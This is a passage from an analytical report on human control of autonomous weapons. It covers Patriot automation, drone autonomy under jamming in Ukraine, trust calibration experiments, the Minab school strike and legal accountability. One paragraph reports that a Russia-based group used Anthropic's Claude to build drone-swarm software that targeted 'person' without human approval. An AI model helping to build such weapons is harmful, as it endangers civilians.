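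Hawley largely agrees, despite having warned the Army about automatic operation since 1992. Operators who supervise too closely during a saturation attack can be overwhelmed or restrict the system too much. Hawley objects to using automatic fire in the wrong place. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army then used that mode at lower altitudes, where there were many friendly aircraft.

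The case for the Octopus is therefore strongest when almost everything in its area is hostile and a mistake destroys only a machine. If it rams a Ukrainian drone by mistake, Ukraine loses two drones. The case is much weaker if a helicopter crew is flying through the same area. Someone can check for friendly aircraft before the raid, authorize automatic fire in a limited area, and end it when the raid is over. That person makes one decision about the raid, with time to think, instead of twelve about individual drones. A supervisor can still stop all firing if a friendly pilot reports being in the area, but should not count on catching an individual bad shot.

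### What helps a supervisor

Where there is time to judge individual targets, requiring consent seems to catch more errors than letting the machine go ahead. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* with 41 people, who each worked with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers, and the participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral. In one condition, the participants marked the soldiers themselves. In others, the software suggested a label, filled one in for them to confirm, or entered one without waiting and let them change it afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues call the last arrangement a veto.

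People identified more targets correctly, with less stress and a lower workload, when the software either filled in the label for them to confirm or entered it subject to their veto. These two arrangements did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. However, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected under the veto, and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. With four drones, then, asking for consent helped people catch more errors than the veto did, without measurably increasing their workload. The advantage could be greater with weapons, because nobody can undo an attack. It could disappear with forty drones, because confirming every label would become a burden.

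Giving people part of the work helps for a similar reason. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, this kind of design saved the 12.1 seconds but also led to more false alarms. For a weapon that needs consent to fire, a false alarm means a delayed or missed shot, which may be acceptable on a quiet patrol but not during a raid.

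Displays matter too, although it is less clear how much. Barnes and colleagues describe simulated convoy missions in which software suggested route changes. Short written explanations made operators less likely to rely on the software when they should not have, while superfluous information made them perform worse. For the Patriot, a useful display might have shown the object's speed next to the missile symbol, so that the crew did not have to press a tab to find it. Cowen and Williams also suggest listing current and upcoming tasks on the screen, so that operators spend less time searching for what needs their attention. They report no figure for how many errors this would prevent.

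Another approach puts a software agent between the person and the machines. In the Army research that Barnes and colleagues describe, the agent monitors several robots and proposes changes when something unexpected happens. The person supervises one agent instead of many robots, which reduces the workload. But a mistake by the agent can affect every robot under it.

Training is harder to fix than a display. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong, showed them incidents like the two shootdowns, and taught them to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that crews still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced something they had never practiced.

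## What happens when the communication link is cut

Even a well-trained supervisor with plenty of time cannot stop a drone that no longer receives their signal. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and often the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. When the link fails, either the software must take over the operator's remaining work or the drone must abandon the mission.

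### From the final approach to the choice of target

Software took over the final approach to the target first. An operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it if the signal fails. Russia began using this kind of machine vision with its Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine deployed drones that attack targets an operator has already selected, and Janes says it did so because of jamming. The Institute for the Study of War notes that such drones could not distinguish targets on their own.

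With these drones the human is still in the loop, because a person chose the target. Losing the link removes only the chance to call off the attack in its last moments.

The problem is harder when jamming starts earlier. A drone that loses its link several kilometers short of the target has nothing to lock onto, because nobody has yet seen the target through its camera. It can turn back or look for something to attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that jamming and heavy losses have pushed Russia toward drones that navigate and select targets without outside communication. Such drones are still uncommon. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until the summer of 2026, the two armies used machine vision at scale only after an operator had picked the target.

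### Operation Spider's Web

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone also carried software that could adjust its flight path after it lost the pilot's signal, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate the drone on impact.

The operators were therefore in the loop, with the software as a backup. The word "prioritize" leaves some doubt about how much the software could do. If an operator marked a row of parked aircraft and the signal then failed, the software may have picked which one to hit. Few commanders would object, since every aircraft in the row was a military target and none could leave quickly. Just Security gives no count of the drones that finished their missions without a signal, so it is unclear how much the backup mattered.

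### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza summarizes its findings. The claim that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who examined its wreckage and that of similar drones. They cite three main pieces of evidence:

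- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The one from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, and it held images of the terrain and code that specified which kinds of objects to attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. They would also fit a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, so the claim that software chose the target depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but it does not show the one that killed the three people. It also reports that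 Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, which identifies the hardware but does not establish what the software did.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators launched the drone toward the gas station, and software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks selected the aim point. The drone then failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If this account is right, the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure, and the drone might have killed the same people even if a human had picked the tank.

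Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. The operators selected the gas station and the drone selected the tank there, so whether a human chose the target depends on which of the two counts as the target. People decided to send explosives to a gas station in a city, although the commander of the city's air defenses told the Times, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Nobody has reported any limit in the drone's instructions that would have protected bystanders.

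### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a Russian drone, is a standard example of a weapon with the human out of the loop, but the sources conflict on whether an operator can control it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports what Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said about the drone in June 2025. According to the directorate, the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but an operator can also fly it by hand over the mobile phone network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. But CSIS thinks the drone is probably fully autonomous, partly because intercepted ones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Both may be right about the drones they describe, since photographs suggest that the Russians changed the design over time.

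Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, described an attack by seven of the drones on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they formed a circle, apparently recognizing one another by the colors on their wings, and then dived toward people at a market and vehicles near a parcel office. Long War Journal suggests two explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones chose them. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

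The first explanation is technically plausible. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that armored vehicles look unlike anything else a drone is likely to see, but a civilian car with soldiers inside looks like any other car unless the drone sees them get in. It also cautions that nobody has established what the Russians trained the V2U to attack. The human's role in the market attack is unknown too, and given the reported manual mode, a person may even have been steering some of the drones.

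### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The case with the least human involvement also has the weakest evidence. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had searched part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator" mode. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they flew three to five kilometers in about ten minutes and then operated by themselves, with nobody able to see their video or intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

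Nobody recorded the attack, so the claim that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from what the piloted drones found. On an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, adds that Kokhanovskyy was not present, that nobody can check the claim independently and that the military did not comment. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly qualifies the claim with "if confirmed".

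Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian officer, told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator involved. This does not contradict Kokhanovskyy, because the regiment had no part in the test. Kokhanovskyy said that the defense ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." By "everything" he meant everything the drones found in the chosen area. Toggweiler doubts that the mode could tell friend from foe.

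Whoever launched the drones chose where and when to release them. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones had no restrictions like the bridge patrol's ban on attacking wheeled vehicles, so releasing them was closer to laying a minefield than to commanding a mission. The release might have been defensible if scouts had established that only Russian soldiers were in the area, but none of the reports mentions such a check.

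### Limits that work without a link

A commander can set several kinds of limits that the machine applies by itself, and each leaves some dangers uncovered.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks on a village or friendly position outside the boundary | Harm to civilians who enter after launch |
| Time | Attacks long after anyone last checked the area | Harm from changes before the time runs out |
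| Target type | Attacks on objects the software correctly recognizes as something else | Misidentification, or an attack on a tank whose crew is surrendering |
| Self-abort | Attacks when sensors disagree or a bystander comes into view | Harm to people the sensors miss |
| Return | Further searching after the link fails or the time runs out | Harm from an attack the drone has already made |

An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the operator's link. Analysts believe the V2U can navigate instead by comparing the ground below with stored images, but Calibre Defence warns that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. An area limit may therefore be least dependable where the fighting is heaviest. A commander can allow for this by keeping a wide margin between the search area and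 anything the drones must not hit, and by setting them to abort if they cannot determine their position accurately.

A time limit is more dependable because a clock works without a signal. How well it protects civilians depends on how far they can travel before it expires. The Bakhmut drones reportedly flew for ten minutes before they began to search. In that time, a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 800 meters, and a car at 40 km/h covers nearly 7 km. If the search then lasted another 20 minutes, a car could arrive from 20 km away. Scouts may be able to check that nobody is within walking distance, but they can rarely rule out traffic within 20 km. A search area with a road through it therefore needs a much shorter time limit or a ban on attacking cars.

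Limits on target type work best for objects that civilians do not have. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The drone should not target a farmer on a tractor, because he emits no radar signal, but an attack on a radar could still harm him if he were working beside it.

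In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Russia-based group had used its model Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The design included a list of friendly forces and logic for returning to base, but it also included "person" as a type of target and required no human approval. The list could protect Russian soldiers, but it would not protect Ukrainian civilians, who would also fall under "person".

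The commander must also decide what the drone does when it loses contact. Returning to base is the safest choice, but it lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the drone finish attacking a target that a human has chosen, but not select a new one. Spider's Web seems to have come close to this, and earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing the link.

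Drones that cannot land safely would need another way to end the mission, such as disarming the warhead. Several of the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and an armed drone lying in a street is still dangerous.

None of these limits lets a drone respond to news that reaches only its headquarters. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire ten minutes after launch, a drone without a link will continue until its time runs out.

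### Whether jamming leaves any other role

Advocates of delegation conclude that a human can now work only as a mission commander. A supervisor is a weak safeguard if the enemy can cut the link at will, so people have to exercise their judgment before launch. Operators are also scarce and exposed. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. It recommends that militaries state where the human belongs in each type of mission and keep human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. A Ukrainian interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) argues that nobody can stop the development of autonomy, because Russia will continue whatever others agree, but still supports leaving the final decision to a human.

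Jamming is a strong reason to automate the final approach, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target. In the same war, the drones of Polozhukhno's regiment lock onto targets and steer themselves over the last few meters. An operator still takes part in selecting the target, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, although Calibre Defence notes that each operator can fly only one of them. Mission command may be the only workable role for long flights through jamming or for large swarms, but other roles are workable when an operator can see the target before the link fails.

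Critics conclude that militaries should use weapons they cannot recall only for narrow purposes, or not at all. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that after jamming begins, only what people decided before launch can count as human control. The operators in the Zaporizhzhia attack, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that it may be impossible to verify afterwards what such a drone saw, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably.

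A drone that has lost its link cannot be recalled, and neither can an artillery shell. But a shell soon lands near a point that someone chose, while a drone that searches for half an hour can attack someone who was nowhere near the area at launch. This difference matters less as the limits on area, time and target type get tighter. A drone that hunts for radar transmitters over open sea for ten minutes is not much harder to accept than artillery, but one that hunts for people near a town is much harder to accept.

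Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* accepts autonomous weapons as long as militaries direct them only at military objectives, and it calls for incident reports and independent investigations. Investigators would need a record of what the drone detected and why it attacked, but the explosion may destroy that record, and without a link the drone cannot send a copy. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's instructions only because its makers had not encrypted them.

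The narrower reading is more convincing for weapons that search for people or ordinary vehicles. Before launching one without a link, a commander needs good reason to expect that no civilians will enter the area before the search ends. Commanders will seldom have such a reason near a road or a village, so there the drone should attack only a target that an operator has already chosen, or turn back.

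## How far to trust the machine

A commander who sends out a drone without a link relies on the drone until its time runs out. A supervisor with a working link also relies on the drone whenever they don't veto an attack. How much either should rely on it depends on how often it is right, which people can overestimate or underestimate.

### Too much trust and too little

*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces the idea of *calibrated trust* to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust in a machine to its trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. Trustworthiness depends on the task and the conditions, so a drone may deserve a lot of trust to navigate but very little to tell a farmer from a soldier.

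Too much trust leads to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. People may act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's output when it is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

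Too little trust can also keep a good machine from ever being shown to work well. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI that controls spacecraft. Operators don't trust the software because it has had too little testing, and they give it few chances to be tested because they don't trust it.

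### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behavior

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain or leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is acting on that trust. A supervisor relies on a machine by approving its target without opening the image, and a commander relies on it by sending it out with wide limits.

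How much a supervisor trusts the software can differ from how much they rely on it. A supervisor who distrusts it may still approve its targets because they arrive too fast to check, and the rules may require even a supervisor who trusts it to check every target.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) measured trust and reliance separately. Eleven students supervised a simulated robot that picked items from shelves, while they tracked a moving ball on another screen. They could let the robot proceed or interrupt it, and they rated their trust in it after each attempt. The average rating was 7.4 after a success and 6.6 after a failure.

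Mangalindan and Srivastava then fitted a model of when people let the robot proceed. For someone with a trust rating of 7 and a typical score on the tracking task, the probability of letting it proceed is about 99 percent when the robot's path is clear and 89 percent when an obstacle blocks it, so reliance can differ even when trust is the same. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eleven people.

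Research on officers' views of military AI mostly measures attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow studied what shapes cadets' trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a similar pattern among senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023 they rated their trust in imaginary AI systems that varied in purpose, precision, autonomy and results. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when humans kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths.

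These preferences seem sensible, but they do not show how the same officers would behave with a screen full of targets. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but trust cannot be calibrated if it ignores how good the machine is.

### When most alarms are false

A machine's accuracy does not by itself settle how far to rely on it. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile, and is right 95 percent of the time on both hostile and harmless objects. It flags 19 of the 20 hostile ones. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 harmless ones, which is 49. Of its 68 flags, only 19 are right:

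19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28 percent.

If 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, an operator who trusts that figure and approves every flag would attack 19 hostile objects and 49 harmless ones. When the software does not flag an object, it is right 931 times out of 932. The operator should therefore trust it far more when it calls an object harmless than when it calls one hostile. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, since software that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate here but would miss every hostile object.

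The value of a flag changes if the software makes fewer false alarms, or if the same software works somewhere with more hostile objects.

| Hostile objects in 1,000 | Harmless objects wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 19 | About 5 | 79% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The software is identical in the first and last rows. During a mass raid, it may be trustworthy enough to fire at whatever it flags, while on a quiet road a flag is only a reason to look more closely. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced conditions much closer to those on the quiet road, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

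Even these percentages hold only if the software performs in the field as it did in testing. Cancro and colleagues point out that a supervisor cannot tell from a test score whether the current case is one of the rare errors, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. An enemy who uses decoys will try to create cases unlike those in the tests.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the cadets heard that its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

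Horowitz and Kahn had already run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with some knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than people who knew very little or a lot. For a fair comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and the public about 18 percent, according to the study's statistical model.

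Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 or so we would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received advice that agreed would count as having rejected it. The figures for following wrong advice are more dependable, since they count only people who switched.

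The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time otherwise. The description barely affected how often members of the public changed theirs. Calibrated trust requires responding to evidence of testing, provided the evidence is true. In this experiment, the description did not indicate accuracy, because the "tested" source was wrong just as often.

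Israeli personnel were also wary of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

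The result is good evidence that these participants trusted the AI less than they trusted a human, but they may still have trusted it too much. Someone who trusts a human more can still approve too many of the AI's bad targets.

Australian cadets seem to have ignored object-recognition labels altogether in experiments run in August and September 2024. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiments in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each of the 81 cadets watched 12 video clips as if operating a remote weapon. In the clips, a stranger carrying a firearm, a phone or a camera appeared near friendly troops. The cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

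Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. Ignoring the labels kept them from being misled by wrong ones, but also from being helped by correct ones. In one series of clips, the cadets did much worse when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, shooting people they should have spared. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard every label. The cadets could also see the object for themselves, whereas a Patriot operator sees only a symbol on a screen.

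None of these experiments had people work for months with a system that was nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time. Operators have far less reason to keep checking a targeting system that is right 99 times out of 100, so automation bias may increase over a long war even if a short experiment finds little of it.

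### Explanations, displayed confidence and training

The Israeli study also tested whether people trust an AI more when they can see the information behind its recommendation. According to Shereshevsky, more detail eliminated the gap in trust between the AI and the human officers. That better matches trust to the AI's reliability only if the detail helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. A persuasive explanation for a bad target would also make people more willing to approve it.

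Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question a system's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the latest satellite image would therefore probably help someone supervising a strike more than a paragraph on why the software chose the building.

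Telling people how accurate a machine is can correct their trust without improving their decisions much. In an experiment Shaw describes, 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labeled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could check a photograph or accept the label. For some of them, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Students who did not know the accuracy rates trusted all four drones about equally. Those who knew the rates and received feedback gave the less accurate drone a lower rating, but identified targets only slightly more accurately.

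Findings on displayed confidence are also hard to compare because, as Cancro and colleagues explain, researchers use "confidence" to mean different things. In one study it meant the software's past accuracy, and in another how closely the current case matched its training data. The second measure is especially useful to a supervisor because a confidence score of 95 percent means very little if the training data contained nothing like the current object.

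Training may help more, though the evidence is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But they also knew more about AI when they started and were better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but this doesn't prove that training caused it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

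Commanders can also build trust gradually. Hobbs and colleagues test spacecraft software in simulation, then on the computer that will fly, then with real sensors and motors, and only then in orbit. In flight, a monitor watches for declining performance, and separate software enforces hard safety limits. On the bridge patrol, a commander could similarly start by having the drones report tanks without attacking, then let them attack with consent, and give them more freedom only after their reports had proved accurate on that kind of road.

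### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Press accounts reported that about 120 children were killed, and a UN fact-finding mission reported more than 150 deaths in total.

The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating the Minab strike, but it had not published its findings by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from a Bloomberg report that relied on anonymous officials. Many other outlets repeated that report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

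The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* sets out the reported sequence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Years before the strike, satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. An American analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

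US Central Command, which carried out the strike, was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site.

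According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says that nothing shows its software failed, and that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Palantir has since reportedly added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a check some of the staff were counting on, though it does not establish that the software malfunctioned.

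The officials and Palantir could both be right. Maven may have worked as designed while people trusted it with a task it did not perform. That would be the second kind of automation bias, in which nobody checks because no alert appears. The available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself, and the head of Central Command has said humans kept final authority over what to attack.

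It is harder to say how much reliance on AI contributed. An outdated database entry can mislead a staff that uses no AI. People with several hours to prepare each list might have noticed the playground, but the order for an overwhelming air assault had also cut the time available. If the reported findings are accurate, Minab is good evidence that staff can misunderstand which checks a system performs, but we cannot infer from it how often they do.

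### How over-trust differs between supervisors and commanders

A supervisor who trusts the machine too much stops checking. In the quiet setting above, where the software flags 68 objects and only 19 of the flags are right, a supervisor who approves 60 flags approves at least 41 on harmless objects. Supervisors lose awareness during long monitoring, which makes this mistake more likely, but an alert supervisor could also make it by taking "95 percent accurate" at face value.

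A commander who trusts the machine too much sets its limits too wide. The bridge patrol's commander might read that the software was right 95 percent of the time on a test range where half the objects were tanks. On the road, perhaps one object in 50 is a tank. If the commander relies on the test result and lets the drones attack anything the software calls a tank, most of their attacks could hit something other than a tank. This mistake would affect every drone on the patrol, whereas a supervisor's lapse may affect only one attack.

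It can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether operators trust a system too much or commanders have accepted too low a confidence threshold. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on each target it proposed. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and say that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. On their account, any over-trust lay mainly in that threshold, and better-trained operators would not have corrected it.

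A commander can also judge a machine's accuracy correctly and still set limits that are too wide. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human staff that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Even if every target is lawful, attacking them all could cause far more destruction. This argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason for a mission order to limit the number of attacks as well as the type of target.

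Each role needs its own records.

| | Supervisor | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sign of too much trust | Approves nearly everything within seconds | Widens the area, time or target types without new tests |
| Possible sign of too little trust | Refuses recommendations that later prove correct | Requires approval for steps the machine performs reliably |
| Records to keep | What the screen displayed, which images the supervisor opened, the time taken and the decision | Every version of the order, the test results behind it and any objections |
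| Useful check | False targets planted in exercises | A comparison of test conditions with those of the mission |

A high approval rate proves little by itself. If 99 percent of the machine's flags are right, a careful supervisor should approve about 99 percent of them. Investigators also need to know which targets were real, and in war they often can't find out. Planted targets avoid this problem because examiners know the right answer in advance.

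The records should also include the instructions operators received. Kahn and colleagues point out that organizations may instruct people, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error is the organization's and not a result of the operator's psychology. For Minab, the most useful records would show whether anyone opened a recent satellite image before the strike and what Central Command had told its staff about the checks Maven performed.

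## Who is accountable for what the machine does

Records like these also help investigators work out who should answer for an unlawful attack. Governments agreed at the UN in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for the use of weapons because machines cannot be held accountable, but they did not settle which humans. The answer depends partly on whether the human was a supervisor or a mission commander, since the two make different decisions at different times.

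### Four kinds of accountability

An unlawful attack can have legal consequences for the state, for the person who committed a crime and for that person's superior. Armed forces can also discipline their members.

| Kind | Who answers | What an investigator must establish | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its forces or by others acting for it | Compensation or other reparation |
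| Individual criminal liability | Someone who committed a war crime or helped with it | A prohibited act, done with the required intent or knowledge | Criminal punishment |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior should have prevented or punished | Criminal punishment |
| Discipline | Any member of the force | A breach of orders, procedures or professional duties | Reprimand, loss of a post or similar |

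State responsibility is the easiest kind of accountability to apply to machines. Under international law, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's own conduct. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that if a military command fields an autonomous system, state responsibility does not depend on who or what carried out the act.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) adds that a state can also be responsible for failing to act, such as by not reviewing whether a new weapon is lawful. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's mistakes in the software, but it is if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians must be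 deliberate to make the state responsible. If it must be, a state could deny responsibility for a drone that mistook a tractor for a tank.

Individual criminal liability is harder to establish because it depends on a person's state of mind. Additional Protocol I covers those who act "wilfully", and the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers those who act intentionally. Negligence is not enough under either treaty, and lawyers dispute whether recklessness is. Bo and colleagues conclude that nobody can be criminally responsible for effects of a weapon they could not have foreseen. The protocol also treats an unlawful attack as a war crime only if it caused death or injury, and opaque software can make the cause difficult to prove.

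Military discipline can cover some carelessness that criminal law does not. In some countries, an officer who fails to seek precise information about a target may be disciplined even if no war crime occurred. But even negligence can be hard to prove when automation bias or a confusing display kept the officer from noticing the risk.

### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

Command responsibility exists because superiors can let crimes happen without taking part in them. To convict a military commander under the Rome Statute, a court must find that:

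1. The commander had effective command and control over subordinates.
2. The subordinates committed a crime or were about to.
3. The commander knew this, or should have known it in the circumstances.
4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

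The third element makes the doctrine attractive for autonomous weapons cases, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the commander intended harm. Bo and colleagues report an argument that commanders would be negligent if they knew about a software update that made a weapon more accurate and failed to install it.

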